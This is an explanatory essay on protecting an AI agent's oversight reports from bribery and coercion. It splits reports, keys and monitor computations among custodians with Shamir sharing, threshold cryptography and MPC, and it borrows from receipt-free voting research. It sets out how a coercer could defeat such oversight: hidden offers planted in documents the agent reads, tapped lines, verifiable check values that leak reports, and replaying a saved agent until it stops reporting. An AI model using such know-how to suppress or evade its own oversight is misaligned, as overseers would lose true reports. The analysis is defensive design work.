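# Splitting AI oversight among custodians: multiparty computation and threshold keys in place of a secret channel

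## The untappable channel and what splitting puts in its place

AI oversight means checking what an artificial intelligence system does and stepping in when it does something it should not. Much of it now concerns AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out whole tasks on their own, including writing messages, calling other software and spending money. The overseer is the legitimate party on whose behalf an agent's conduct is checked. The overseer usually learns about that conduct from a report, written either by the agent or by a monitor, a second model or program that reads the agent's activity and returns a verdict. People can lose money or their jobs because of a report, so some will want to suppress it. One defence is to divide the report, or the key that opens it, among several organisations called custodians. No custodian can then read the report alone, and an outsider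 who wants to read it has to win over more than one of them.

For example, a company might buy parts through an AI purchasing agent that collects bids, negotiates and places orders. The agent has instructions to report irregular deals to the company's audit office, which is the overseer here. One supplier has been padding its invoices and wants the agent to stay silent. It can pay or threaten the employee who operates the agent, or hide an offer in the documents that the agent reads. The supplier is a coercer, an outsider who bribes or threatens and then wants proof of obedience. Without proof, the employee can keep the money and still let the reports go through. Such proof is called a receipt, which is any evidence that lets someone show a coercer what they reported. An arrangement has coercion resistance if the coercer cannot tell whether the party under pressure obeyed.

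The company proposes three custodians: the cloud provider whose machines run the agent, an outside evaluator of AI systems, and the company's industry regulator. Any two of them together could open a report.

Overseers can be pressured as well as the agent's operator. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), a threat model, lists bribery and coercion among the ways to compromise them. The user, like the supplier, may have a stake. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that an artificial agent has at least two masters, its producer and its user, and it could inform on both.

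### Why encryption leaves a receipt

Election researchers met this problem first, because a voter who can prove how she voted can sell her vote or lose her job over it. Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, observed that all earlier verifiable secret-ballot protocols let voters carry away such a proof, or receipt, whereas an ordinary polling booth does not. They found the same defect in all general protocols for multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a public result from private inputs. Since multiparty computation is one of the main tools for splitting oversight, dividing a computation among custodians does not by itself eliminate receipts.

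If the agent encrypts each report with the overseer's public key, a supplier who copies every message can't read the reports, unless the agent helps. Modern encryption mixes a random number into each message. Without it, the supplier could encrypt "nothing irregular" itself and compare the result with what the agent sent. An agent that cooperates can reveal the number, which makes that comparison possible again.

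A small example of ElGamal encryption, in the form that *Efficient Receipt-Free Voting Based on Homomorphic Encryption* (Hirt and Sako, 2000) adopts for votes, shows the mechanism. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. The overseer picks the secret key 6 and publishes 18, the remainder of 2⁶ = 64. To send a value v (0 for "nothing irregular", 1 for "irregular deal"), the agent draws a random number a and sends the pair (2ᵃ, 3ᵛ × 18ᵃ). With a = 4, silence becomes (16, 4) and a report becomes (16, 12). The overseer raises the first number to the secret key, which gives 16⁶ = 4, and divides the second number by the result. An answer of 1 means silence and an answer of 3 means a report.

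The supplier copies the pair (16, 4) off the network and asks the operator for a. The operator answers 4. The supplier computes 2⁴ and 18⁴, gets 16 and 4, and knows that the agent kept quiet. The operator could not have lied about a, because 4 is the only exponent from 0 to 10 for which 2ᵃ leaves 16. With numbers this small, the supplier could find a by trying each exponent. Real systems use numbers too large for that, so the supplier has to get a from someone who knows it.

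Telling the agent to delete the random number after use does not prevent coercion. Magkos, Burmester and Chrissikopoulos warn in *Receipt-freeness in Large-scale Elections without Untappable Channels* that the coercer may have chosen the number beforehand and forced the sender to use it. They add that giving the sender the decryption key does not help, since the key and the copied message together are also a receipt. Deniable encryption, which lets a sender lie later about how a message decrypts, helps a voter who wants to lie, but a bribed operator is more like a voter who wants to sell her vote. Hirt and Sako object that deniable encryption does not stop such a voter, because she can deliberately make her own encryption undeniable.

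### The channel that elections asked for

Receipt-free election schemes therefore called for an untappable channel, one whose content stays hidden from outsiders, so that its users can later lie about it without anyone catching them. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, stress that the secrecy must be information-theoretically perfect, meaning that no amount of computing power helps the eavesdropper, and that even encryption does not provide it. Hirt and Sako require the protection to be physical. The recipient may record everything that comes down the channel but must be unable to prove to a third party what it was, and even a coercer in the voter's home must be unable to listen in. They reason that if the coercer can tap every line between the voter and the authorities, the voter's key and random numbers amount to a receipt.

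An untappable channel in one direction can be enough. Hirt and Sako mention that an authority can use it to send the voter a one-time pad, a string of random numbers that masks a single message, and the voter can mask her answer with that pad. Only she and the authority know the pad, so she can name a different one that makes the masked message decode to whatever answer she wants to claim.

People can use booths and sealed envelopes as untappable channels, and Juels and colleagues suggest the post for one step of their voting scheme. An AI agent has nothing comparable. Its operator can read its memory and log its random numbers, and its host carries all its traffic. In discussing human whistleblowers at AI companies, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that standard secure-communication tools such as TLS, VPNs and Tor were never meant for people under video surveillance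 or with backdoors in their computers. A software agent always works under roughly those conditions.

### Sharing a secret among three custodians

Secret sharing goes at the problem from the recipient's side, by making what any one recipient holds useless on its own. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, began with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. Mechanical locks can do it, but the cheapest solution takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir replaced the locks with a curve. To set a threshold of t out of n, the person with the secret s picks a random polynomial

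q(x) = s + a₁x + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

modulo a prime number larger than both s and n, and hands the i-th custodian the value q(i) as its share. Any t points determine the polynomial and therefore s, which is its value at zero. With t − 1 points, every secret remains possible.

For a threshold of two, the curve is a straight line. Suppose the purchasing agent's report is a code from 0 to 10, where 0 means "nothing irregular" and 4 means "padded invoice", and all arithmetic is modulo 11. To send 4, the agent draws a random slope, here 5, so its line is q(x) = 4 + 5x. The cloud provider gets q(1) = 9. The evaluator gets q(2) = 14, which is 3 modulo 11, and the regulator gets q(3) = 19, which is 8. If the evaluator and the regulator combine their shares, they can subtract 3 from 8 to find the slope, 5, then subtract the slope twice from 3 to find q(0) = −7, which is 4 modulo 11.

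Suppose that the supplier buys the cloud provider's share, the 9, and nothing else. For each of the eleven possible reports there is exactly one line through that point:

| Report | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope that fits | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Evaluator's share would be | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
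| Regulator's share would be | 5 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 7 |

The agent drew its slope at random, with each slope equally likely, so the 9 gives the supplier no reason to favour one column over another. More computing power would not change this, so the secrecy is absolute, as it is with an untappable channel.

Sharing also leaves the operator some room to lie. When the supplier demands the slope, the operator can answer 9 instead of 5, which changes the claimed report to 0 and agrees with the share that the supplier bought. But that answer implies shares of 7 and 5 for the evaluator and the regulator, who really hold 3 and 8, so the lie would have failed if the supplier had bought the evaluator's share instead. Two lines that start from different secrets cross at most once, so in a 2-of-3 arrangement a false story can match only one custodian's share. An operator who does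 not know which custodian sold a share has one chance in three of picking the right lie. Hirt and Sako reach a similar condition for elections, where the voter stays safe when some authorities collude with the coercer, provided that she knows one who does not. Juels and colleagues call that a strong assumption, and it seems at least as strong for a purchasing department.

Tuinstra and Benaloh's own scheme for several authorities had each voter divide her vote with Shamir's polynomials. People believed it was receipt-free for some years, until Hirt and Sako showed that a voter could make a receipt from the random choices the scheme left to her, even though the shares themselves leaked nothing. The voter has to prove that her hidden vote is a valid 0 or 1, so she submits a series of vote pairs, each with one 0 and one 1 in random order. For each pair, a coin toss decides whether she opens it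 or shows how its order relates to that of the first pair. A voter who wants to sell her vote derives all the orders from a password with a hash function, a public recipe that turns any text into a fixed string of bits. She gives the password to the buyer, who recomputes the orders and checks them against what the proof disclosed. With n pairs to test, a false claim survives with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ.

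### Working with a secret that nobody holds

Custodians often need to do more than store shares. Multiparty computation (MPC) lets them compute a function of shared data while each sees only its own shares and the output. Addition is easy because if every custodian adds its shares of two reports, the results are valid shares of the sum. The three custodians could therefore count irregular deals over a year and reveal only the total. Multiplication requires them to exchange messages. *SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such protocols, distinguishes two kinds of misbehaviour that a protocol may have to survive. Semi-honest security protects against custodians who follow the protocol but try to learn more from the data they handle. Malicious security protects against custodians who deviate from the protocol, and it guarantees that the honest ones either get the correct output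 or detect a problem and stop.

Suppose that, on the agent's line, the cloud provider submits 7 instead of its true share, 9. Combined with the evaluator's 3, this gives a line that starts at 0, so the report of a padded invoice now reads "nothing irregular". A semi-honest guarantee does not cover this case, because it holds only if nobody submits a false share. The regulator's 8 would expose the fraud, since the three points no longer lie on one line, but only if someone asks for the third share and checks.

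Threshold cryptography applies the same idea to keys. In NIST (2026), a set of slides from the American standards institute, the parties first divide the secret key into shares and then use MPC to decrypt or sign with the divided key. In threshold decryption the key never exists in one place. If the ElGamal key 6 is shared along the line 6 + 3x (modulo 11, because the powers of 2 repeat after eleven steps), the cloud provider holds 9, the evaluator 1 and the regulator 4. To decrypt the pair (16, 12), the evaluator raises 16 to the power of its share and gets 16, and the regulator does the same and gets 16⁴ = 9. The interpolation formula gives the exponents 3 and 9 for combining these results, and 16³ × 9⁹ = 4 modulo 23. The overseer computed the same number earlier with the whole key. Dividing 12 by 4 gives 3, which means a report.

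A threshold signature is a single signature that takes at least t of the n key-share holders to produce. In Shamir's earlier example, company cheques need three executives, each with a magnetic card, and the signing device briefly reassembles the key and then destroys it. Threshold signing never reassembles the key, which removes the chance to steal it from the device. NIST uses f for the number of corrupted parties a scheme can tolerate, whereas t here is the number of custodians needed to act, so for the secrecy of a key f = t − 1.

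An enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a processor meant to hide data from the machine's operator. It can also attest to which program it is running by sending a verifiable fingerprint. In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) caution that enclaves generally do not hide the pattern in which a program reads its memory, and they cite many attacks on Intel's SGX, a widely known design. A single enclave is therefore a single point of attack, and Dauterman and colleagues recommend using several enclaves of different makes, controlled by different parties.

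### Wires exchanged for institutions

A designer who relies on a secret channel assumes that no outsider can observe what the agent sends the overseer, or get anyone to prove what was sent. A designer who splits the report 2-of-3 assumes that the supplier will never obtain two shares. This is the non-collusion assumption, which holds that fewer custodians than the security limit will pool their shares, whether by choice, theft or compulsion. Security then depends on the conduct of a cloud provider, an evaluator and a regulator rather than on a communication link, and the assumption has to hold for as long as the report could hurt anyone. It is also hard to check, since a custodian can copy its share for the supplier without changing the original. Dauterman and colleagues note that many academic designs assume servers that do not collude and leave open who should run them. If one developer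 administers all the servers, a single stolen password exposes every share, however many cloud companies host them.

Splitting also only partly replaces the untappable channel. Election researchers mostly used both. Hirt and Sako divide the decryption key among authorities, who they generally assume do not collude with the vote-buyer, but they also keep the untappable channel and write that some physical assumption seems inevitable. Magkos and colleagues tried to do without the channel by moving the random numbers into a tamper-resistant smartcard, but they concede in a note that the link between voter and card must still be untappable. Juels and colleagues then found a flaw in the scheme. If the coercer fixes the voter's challenge to the card in advance, the card's proof becomes one the voter can pass on.

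In the purchasing example, the remaining wire runs from the agent to the custodians through the cloud provider's machines. Suppose the agent encrypts one share to each custodian in the ordinary way. The cloud provider copies the three encrypted shares as they leave, and the bribed operator supplies the slope and the random numbers. The supplier repeats the encryption and compares the results, as it did with the pair (16, 4). It now has a complete receipt with the help of only one custodian, although the arrangement was supposed to require two. *Sharing The Secret* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026), which describes a prototype of a monitor split among several computers, avoids this difficulty by assuming a private channel between every pair of machines. That assumption is ordinary for the paper's goal, which is privacy between a system and its inspectors against semi-honest parties,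 but for coercion resistance it brings back much of what the split was meant to replace.

The threshold therefore gives the protection it appears to give only if the party under pressure neither chooses nor sees the random numbers that hide the report, or if nobody who might help the supplier can copy the traffic. An enclave around the agent's encryption step could meet the first condition, but it would require trusting a chip maker. If either condition holds, the supplier has to corrupt two institutions. That seems better than relying on one recipient and one cable, though how much better depends on who the institutions are.

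As of October 2026, there was no known account of a deployed AI oversight system that splits reports or keys to resist coercion. The components are in use for other purposes. Dauterman and colleagues describe how Firefox has collected usage statistics through two servers, its own and one belonging to the nonprofit ISRG, so that neither sees an individual's data. According to Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, custody of digital assets relies on t-of-n approval. *Guardian* is the closest to AI oversight. It is a design for a payment wallet that divides the signing key among an AI agent, a policy checker and a human, any two of whom can sign. It limits what the agent may spend but does not hide what the agent has reported.

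Work on agent accountability is meanwhile moving in the opposite direction, toward signed records of what agents do. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) surveys several recent projects that produce such records and proposes another, in which every service an agent calls signs a receipt, encrypts it to the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. The purpose is sound, because an operator who controls the agent can falsify the agent's own logs but cannot forge someone else's signature. But each entry also includes, unencrypted, an identifier of the service's key and a fingerprint of the agent's access token. If the audit office's reporting service issued such receipts, an operator could give the supplier the token's fingerprint, and the supplier could then search for matching entries under the service's key. A single match would show that the agent had contacted the service.

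## Working out what a coercer can still see and demand

Shamir's shares protect against someone who copies a few of them and has no other information, but a coercer can learn more. The supplier in the purchasing example can copy a share, ask the employee who operates the agent what the other shares were, and compare the answer with everything it can observe. It can also give orders before the report goes out. For each way of splitting the report, the designer must work out what the supplier can see without the operator's help and which of the operator's answers it could check.

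Küsters and Truderung (2018) define coercion resistance in *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols*. The coercer gives the voter a program to run in place of the behaviour she would choose. The system resists coercion if she always has a counter-strategy, a second program that achieves what she wanted without the coercer being able to tell. Whichever of the two programs she runs, everything the coercer sees must be consistent with her having run the other. They also prove that, for protocols of the usual kind, it is enough to find a counter-strategy against one program, which forwards every message to the coercer and sends only what the coercer dictates.

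The purchasing agent's goal is for the audit office to learn of the padded invoices. The coercer orders the agent to report nothing irregular and to hand over every number it used along the way.

### A lie that holds until someone publishes a check

Suppose two custodians, the cloud provider and the evaluator, each get one share, and the overseer needs both to read the report. The agent draws one share at random and chooses the other so that the two add up to the report modulo 11. To report 1, which stands for an irregular deal, it sends 7 to the cloud provider and 5 to the evaluator, because 7 + 5 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. The supplier taps the line to the cloud provider and reads the 7, but can't learn anything about the report from that share alone.

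The supplier had demanded a report of 0, so it asks the operator for the evaluator's share. The operator answers 4. Since 7 + 4 = 11, which is 0 modulo 11, this answer is consistent with the operator having obeyed, and nothing the supplier has seen contradicts it. As long as the supplier taps only that line, splitting the report works as well as using an untappable channel.

Besides secrecy, the company may want protection against false shares. If the cloud provider handed in 6 instead of 7, the two shares would add up to 0 and the report would be lost. The usual protection is for the agent to publish a check value for each share. Anyone can compute the check value from the share, but when the numbers are large, no one can feasibly recover the share from it. If the check value is 4 raised to the share, modulo 23, the agent publishes 8 for the 7 and 12 for the 5. A false 6 gives 4⁶ = 2 (modulo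 23), which does not match the 8, so the overseer catches the cloud provider.

The supplier can use the same values to catch the operator. When the operator answers 4, the supplier computes 4⁴ = 3, compares it with the published 12, and knows that the operator lied, without ever touching the evaluator's line. An operator who did obey could prove it by naming the true share, so verifiable sharing has created a receipt.

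In this simple form the check values give away even more. Their product is 8 × 12 = 96, which is 4 modulo 23, or 4¹. Anyone who tries the eleven possible reports can find the right one from that product without a tap or a bribe, and larger numbers would not help while the list of possible reports stays short. A designer can hide the shares by mixing an extra random number into each check value. But an honest checker needs that number too, so someone has to keep it, and the supplier can demand it from the operator. In the usual constructions, finding a different share and number that fit the same check value is as hard as breaking the underlying cryptography, so the operator still has only one answer that works.

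### Proofs that convince only their recipient

Voting researchers have two responses to this conflict between verifiability and deniability. One is the designated-verifier proof, which shows that either a claim is true or the prover knows the recipient's private key. The recipient knows that nobody else has the key, so the claim must be true. An outsider can't draw that conclusion, because the recipient could have written the proof alone.

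In elections, the authority sends a designated-verifier proof to the voter, who is the one under pressure. She holds the key, so she can forge a proof for whatever she wants the coercer to believe. The purchasing agent, however, sends the proof instead of receiving it. If it proves to the evaluator that the share is 5, only the evaluator can forge a matching proof for 4. Simply attaching designated-verifier proofs to the agent's messages would therefore protect the evaluator instead of the agent.

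The exchange would have to run the other way. This version is inferred from voting protocols, and there is no known test of it with AI agents. The evaluator draws the 5, posts an encrypted copy in public so that it can't change the number later, and sends the 5 to the agent with a designated-verifier proof that it matches the posted copy. The agent subtracts 5 from its report and sends out 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The supplier sees the 7. The operator claims that the evaluator's number was 4, which would make the report 0, and backs the claim with a proof the agent forged using its own key. This is Hirt and Sako's one-time pad with a proof attached, and like theirs it works only if the supplier can't see the pad arrive. The evaluator must also not sell the pad.

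The other reply, re-randomisation, takes away the random numbers an operator could hand over. A separate device mixes fresh randomness into an encrypted message without decrypting it. In the earlier ElGamal example, the agent used the random number 4 to encrypt a report of an irregular deal as (16, 12). The device draws a 3, multiplies the first part by 2³ and the second by 18³, and posts (13, 18), which the overseer decrypts to the same report. If the supplier asks for the random number, the operator can truthfully say 4, but encrypting with 4 gives (16, 4) for silence and (16, 12) for a report, and neither matches the posted pair. To link the original pair to the posted one, the operator would need the device's 3.

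The sender also has to know that the device did not change the message, and an ordinary proof of that would be a new receipt. Küsters and Truderung analyse a voting protocol by Lee and colleagues in which each voter owns a tamper-resistant randomiser that re-encrypts her ballot and gives her a designated-verifier proof, which convinces only her. However, the protocol assumes that the exchange between the voter and her randomiser is entirely private, so it still needs part of the protected channel. A coercer can also easily force a voter to abstain, because she signs her ballot before it goes on the public board and the coercer can check whether her signature appears there.

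### Knowing which line is safe

The operator in the example escaped detection because the lie was about the evaluator's share and the tap was on the cloud provider's line. If the operator had changed the 7 to a 6 instead, the supplier would have noticed at once.

If all n shares are needed to reconstruct the report, an operator who lies about it must change at least one share, and changing more raises the risk of being caught. If the supplier has tapped k of the n lines and the operator picks one share to change at random, the supplier catches the lie with probability k/n. Each tap therefore weakens the protection against coercion, even though an eavesdropper learns nothing about the report until it has tapped every line. With nine of ten lines tapped, the supplier catches nine lies in ten.

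A lower threshold makes lying harder still. If any t of the n custodians can open the report, a false story can agree with at most t − 1 of the true shares. If there is a single tap and the operator doesn't know where it is, the operator gets away with the lie with probability (t − 1)/n. That probability is four in five when all five custodians must cooperate, two in five when any three of the five are enough, and one in three for the original 2-of-3 arrangement. The company may have good reasons to let a few custodians act without the rest, but each custodian it can do without gives the supplier another share to check the operator's story against.

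Repeated lying increases the risk of getting caught. Suppose the supplier moves one tap at random among ten lines every week, all ten shares are needed, and the operator has to lie weekly for a year. The chance of never getting caught is 0.9⁵², or about 0.4 percent. A bribed employee would probably care about these odds, but Küsters and Truderung's definition doesn't include them because it covers only what is possible and leaves probabilities to later work.

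An operator who knows of one safe line can lie about the share sent over it every time. Juels and colleagues consider a similar problem for a voter who gets her secret from several registrars, and they identify three situations in which she can safely fake it. In the first, the coercer has corrupted none of the registrars. In the second, she knows which minority the coercer has corrupted, so she tells the truth about their shares and changes one from a registrar that is still honest, backing it with a forged designated-verifier proof. In the third, some mechanism forces her to erase the record of which registrar sent which share, so the coercer has nothing to check her story against.

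Forced erasure looks unpromising for the purchasing agent, because the agent runs on machines whose owner can log everything. Assuming that no custodian is corrupt removes the reason for splitting oversight among them. The remaining option is for the company to know which connection is safe. It would have to establish this in advance, for instance by guarding one connection to the regulator so well that the supplier could not plausibly tap it. The company would then need one untappable channel, but it could tolerate taps on its other connections.

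### Fake credentials and the protected meeting

A coercer can also give orders that don't require a receipt. Juels and colleagues describe three such attacks. In a forced-abstention attack, the coercer forbids a voter to vote and checks the public record for her name. In a randomisation attack, the coercer makes her submit random material, and her own choice is probably lost even if neither of them knows what her ballot says. In a simulation attack, the coercer takes her keys and votes in her place.

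All three have plausible counterparts in oversight, although this too is an inference from voting. The supplier could order the agent to send nothing and watch the lines, or to send random shares that decode to a meaningless report. It could also take the agent's reporting key and file clean reports itself. The company can counter the order to send nothing by having the agent report every day, whether or not anything happened, so that a missing report alerts the audit office. Daily reporting would not stop the supplier from filing clean reports with a stolen key.

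Juels and colleagues address this with a credential that the voter can fake. When she registers, the registrar gives her a random secret string and posts an encrypted copy beside her name on the voter roll. To vote, she encrypts her choice and the string, attaches proofs that they are well-formed, and posts the result through an anonymous channel. Once voting ends, talliers who jointly hold the decryption key remove duplicates. They then shuffle and re-encrypt the ballots and the roll so that nobody can trace an entry, and they compare each ballot's encrypted string with the strings on the roll. The comparison reveals only whether two encrypted values are equal. The talliers discard ballots whose strings match nothing on the roll and decrypt the choices on the others.

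A voter under pressure can give the coercer a made-up string and call it her credential. The coercer can vote with it, and the talliers will drop that ballot without revealing whose it was. She casts her own vote at another time. To test the string, the coercer would have to decrypt the roll, which takes a majority of the talliers. For the same reason, a voter who wants to sell her vote cannot prove that the string she offers is her real credential.

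The anonymous channel is essential because a coercer who can see who took part can punish anyone who voted after being told to abstain. The number of comparisons the talliers make grows with the square of the number of voters, which limits the original scheme to small elections but would hardly matter to a company with a few dozen agents.

Even under a perfect scheme, the coercer sees the published result. Juels and colleagues therefore compare a real coercer with an ideal one who sees only the final tally, and they call a scheme coercion-resistant if the real one does at most negligibly better. Sometimes the tally alone is enough to coerce someone. A coercer who knows that all hundred other voters will turn out can threaten to punish the remaining one if the count comes to 101. Similarly, if only the purchasing agent could have known about the invoices and the audit office opens an inquiry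 the next morning, the supplier can guess who reported. Küsters and Truderung suggest that an authority should cast some ballots with invalid credentials, so that the coercer's discarded ballot does not stand out. An audit office could similarly open some inquiries at random, without a report.

The scheme still needs an untappable channel at registration, when the voter receives the real string, and a registrar that doesn't leak it. *Civitas* (Clarkson, Chong and Myers, 2008) is a working voting system that divides this registrar among several registration tellers. Each teller generates a share of the voter's credential and posts an encrypted copy. The voter collects the shares, each with a designated-verifier proof that it matches the posted copy, and combines them. Nobody can forge or leak the credential unless all the tellers collude. To make a fake credential, the voter uses her private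 key to produce false shares that look like real ones.

Civitas divides the registrar among several tellers but still needs a protected channel. According to Küsters and Truderung, it assumes that at least one registration teller is honest, that the voter knows which one, and that she can reach that teller over an untappable channel. If she does not know which teller to trust, they write, the system no longer resists coercion. Even with ten tellers, she would therefore still need one untappable channel. The extra complexity does allow Civitas to tolerate corruption of every other teller and tapping of every other channel.

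Those assumptions were too weak. Küsters and Truderung found that a dishonest teller can tell the coercer who has registered, so the coercer can order a voter to stay away and check that she did. The coercer can also demand her private key before she registers and pass it to a dishonest teller, who can use it to forge the proof for a worthless share. The voter then can't be sure that her credential works. Küsters and Truderung could prove Civitas secure if all the tellers are honest, if the voter only wants to stop the coercer from voting in her name, or if the coercer gives no unusual orders until she has registered. The last condition is harder to meet for an AI agent, because its operator may have every key from the day of installation, whereas a voter may register long before anyone thinks of coercing her.

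### One booth instead of several registrars

Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2025) returned to a single registrar in *TRIP*, the registration part of an online voting system called Votegral. They object that visiting several tellers is a burden nobody has tested on real voters, and that an election authority would have to explain to the public that none of the officials it hired and trained deserves full trust.

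In TRIP, the voter enters a privacy booth, where a kiosk prints one real paper credential and as many fake ones as she likes. The booth serves as the untappable channel. She needs to know which credential is real without being able to prove it to anyone else, and TRIP achieves this through the order in which the kiosk prints the parts of a proof.

In a small example of this type of proof, a prover wants to show that she knows the exponent x = 5, for which 4ˣ = 12 modulo 23. She picks a random number, 9, and publishes the commitment 4⁹ = 13. The verifier then picks a random challenge, 3, and the prover answers with 9 + 3 × 5 = 24, which is 2 modulo 11. The verifier confirms that 4² = 16 equals 13 × 12³. A cheat who learns the challenge in advance doesn't need the exponent. She chooses the answer 2 first, divides 4² by 12³ to get 13, and presents that as her commitment. Both transcripts consist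 of the numbers 13, 3 and 2, so only someone who saw the commitment appear before the challenge has evidence that the prover knows x.

For a real credential, the kiosk prints the commitment, the voter picks an envelope with a random challenge already on it, and the kiosk prints the answer. For a fake one, she shows the kiosk the envelope before it prints the commitment. The finished papers look alike, so she marks the envelopes in her own way to tell them apart at home.

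Printing one real and one fake credential took 19.7 seconds on the slowest of four machines, excluding the time a person needs to handle the paper. In a study with 150 participants, 83 percent created a real credential and cast a mock vote with it. Among those given security instruction, 47 percent noticed and reported a misbehaving kiosk, compared with 10 percent of those without it. Merino and colleagues calculate that even at the lower rate, a dishonest kiosk would have less than a 1 percent chance of cheating 50 voters without being reported. These detection figures concern kiosks that steal votes. A voter under coercion must also trust that the registrar is not working with the coercer, and the printing order does not protect her against such collusion.

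Votegral still splits the tallying among several servers, which the voter never has to deal with. It gives up splitting only at the step where the protected channel was needed anyway. A company could likewise install an agent's credential once, in a place the operator can't observe, and divide the later processing among custodians. TRIP's method probably wouldn't transfer, because it depends on a witness whose memory the coercer can't search, and an agent's log would record which number came first.

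### How many lines a listener or a tamperer can spoil

Voting schemes concentrate the protection in a single meeting. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission* (Dolev, Dwork and colleagues, 1993) addresses a different problem, in which two honest parties share no key and are connected by many ordinary lines, some of which an adversary controls. The lines must have no machine in common. The paper's algorithms do not depend on any computation being hard, so the secrecy is as absolute as in Shamir's scheme.

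If the adversary only listens, and to at most k lines, k + 1 lines are enough. The sender splits the message into k + 1 shares, all of which are needed to recover it, and sends one share on each line, so the adversary always lacks at least one. With only k lines, the adversary could hear everything.

An adversary who can also alter messages is harder to withstand. Desmedt and Wang (2018), in *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission Revisited*, restate the results of Dolev and colleagues for this case. Perfect secrecy and reliability take 3k + 1 lines if every line runs only from sender to receiver, but 2k + 1 are enough if the lines run in both directions.

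| Lines under the adversary's control | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines needed against listening | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lines needed against tampering, two-way | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Lines needed against tampering, one-way | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The one-way figure follows from the error correction built into secret sharing. If k shares must reveal nothing and k + 1 must be enough to recover the message, the receiver of n shares can correct at most (n − k − 1)/2 false ones, so correcting k requires n = 3k + 1. With two-way lines, the receiver can report what arrived, which helps the sender find the corrupt lines. But 2k lines are too few in either case, because the adversary can send consistent false data over its half of the lines and the receiver can't tell which half is correct.

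These figures are for perfect reliability. Desmedt and Wang show that 2k + 1 one-way lines are enough if the parties accept a small chance of failure. The sender computes a set of tags for each share and sends the keys for checking them over the other lines. The receiver accepts a share only if it passes the check with at least k + 1 of the keys. For two-way lines, Kurosawa and Suzuki's *Truly Efficient 2-Round Perfectly Secure Message Transmission Scheme* (2008) gives a method that uses the minimum of 2k + 1 lines in two rounds and keeps the computation manageable for both sides.

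A company worried about one corrupt line would therefore need three custodians who can answer the agent, or four who only receive. But this theory assumes that nobody questions the sender afterwards. Any two shares open the report in each of these arrangements, so the earlier formula applies with t = 2. An operator who must lie without knowing which line is tapped succeeds one time in two with two lines, one in three with three, and one in four with four, so adding lines to defeat tampering makes the lie less likely to succeed.

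The purchasing agent's lines are not even separate, since they all run through the cloud provider's machines.

### The machine where the report begins

Before anyone splits a report, it exists in one piece on some machine. Voting researchers mostly leave attacks on the equivalent machine, the voter's device, out of scope. Juels and colleagues assume that coercion happens at a distance and that the coercer doesn't continuously watch the voter or monitor her hard drive. Clarkson and colleagues require voters to trust the device on which they vote, and they exclude a coercer who controls the voter throughout the election. Chaum, Carback and colleagues, in *Votexx*, repeat an axiom, which they credit to Hirt and Sako, that no voting system can tell the adversary from the voter if the adversary has, knows and is everything that the voter has, knows and is.

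Whoever runs an AI agent is close to being that adversary, with access to its memory, keys and traffic. The agent can't deceive a supplier who has the same access. The supplier could read the report before the agent splits it, would see the real credential beside the fake one, and could watch the agent forge a proof.

Unlike a human voter, an agent can also be replayed. An operator who has saved the agent's complete state, including the source of its random numbers, can run it again on the same documents and read what it writes. A supplier could use such a copy to test whether the agent would report its invoices, then rewrite them until the copy no longer reported them. Random numbers from outside the machine would change the shares in each run but probably not the agent's judgement of an invoice. Voting research contains no measurements of this risk, which follows from assuming a trusted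 device when the agent's device belongs to someone else.

Chaum and colleagues offer a partial remedy for voters whose keys have all leaked. The voter gives a copy of her keys to one or more helpers, called hedgehogs, who watch the public record. If a ballot appears that she didn't want, she or a helper can cancel it by proving they know the key without revealing it, and nobody can trace or stop the cancellation. She still can't get her own choice counted, because the coercer could cancel that as well. The scheme assumes an untappable channel between the voter and her helper for one or two contacts, and Chaum and colleagues write that every coercion-resistant system must assume such a channel somewhere.

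For the purchasing agent, the evaluator could act as the helper, with the power to void a month of clean reports. The supplier would then be paying for silence it couldn't count on. The audit office would learn only that it should distrust those reports, not what the agent had seen. Because the operator can observe any call for help the agent makes, the evaluator would need its own view of the company's orders and invoices to know when to step in.

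## Choosing which part of oversight to split

So far, the company in the purchasing example has split only the agent's report. Its custodians could instead share the power to approve the agent's actions, the key to its activity log, or the computation a monitor uses to check that activity. They could also run the agent on shares. The table lists these options roughly in order of how much equipment and computation they need, from least to most. The coercer in the fourth column can watch the traffic but has no help from the operator or a custodian.

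| What the custodians split | The agent's operator sees | One custodian sees | The coercer sees | Where plaintext exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to approve an action | Everything, including who approved | The action it has to judge | That the agent asked, and whether the action went ahead | On the agent's machine and with every custodian asked |
| Key to the activity log | Each action as it happens | Sealed entries, their number and timing | That entries exist and that someone opens some of them | On the agent's machine, where the log is written, and with the overseer after an opening |
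| The report | The report as the agent writes it | One share | That the agent sent something, and any share it taps | On the agent's machine, and with the overseer once it combines the shares |
| The monitor's computation | The agent's activity, but not the verdict | Shares of the activity and the verdict | The amount and timing of traffic | On the agent's machine; the verdict also with the overseer |
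| The agent's own computation | The instructions it gives and the results it gets | Shares of everything | Whatever the agent sends to outsiders | Where instructions enter and results leave |

In every row except the last, an operator with full control of the agent's machine can still read everything on it. Running the agent on shares would prevent this, but the custodians would have to carry out every step of a large language model jointly, which takes far more computing resources than any other option. Some plaintext would remain even then, because the supplier has to be able to read the agent's emails.

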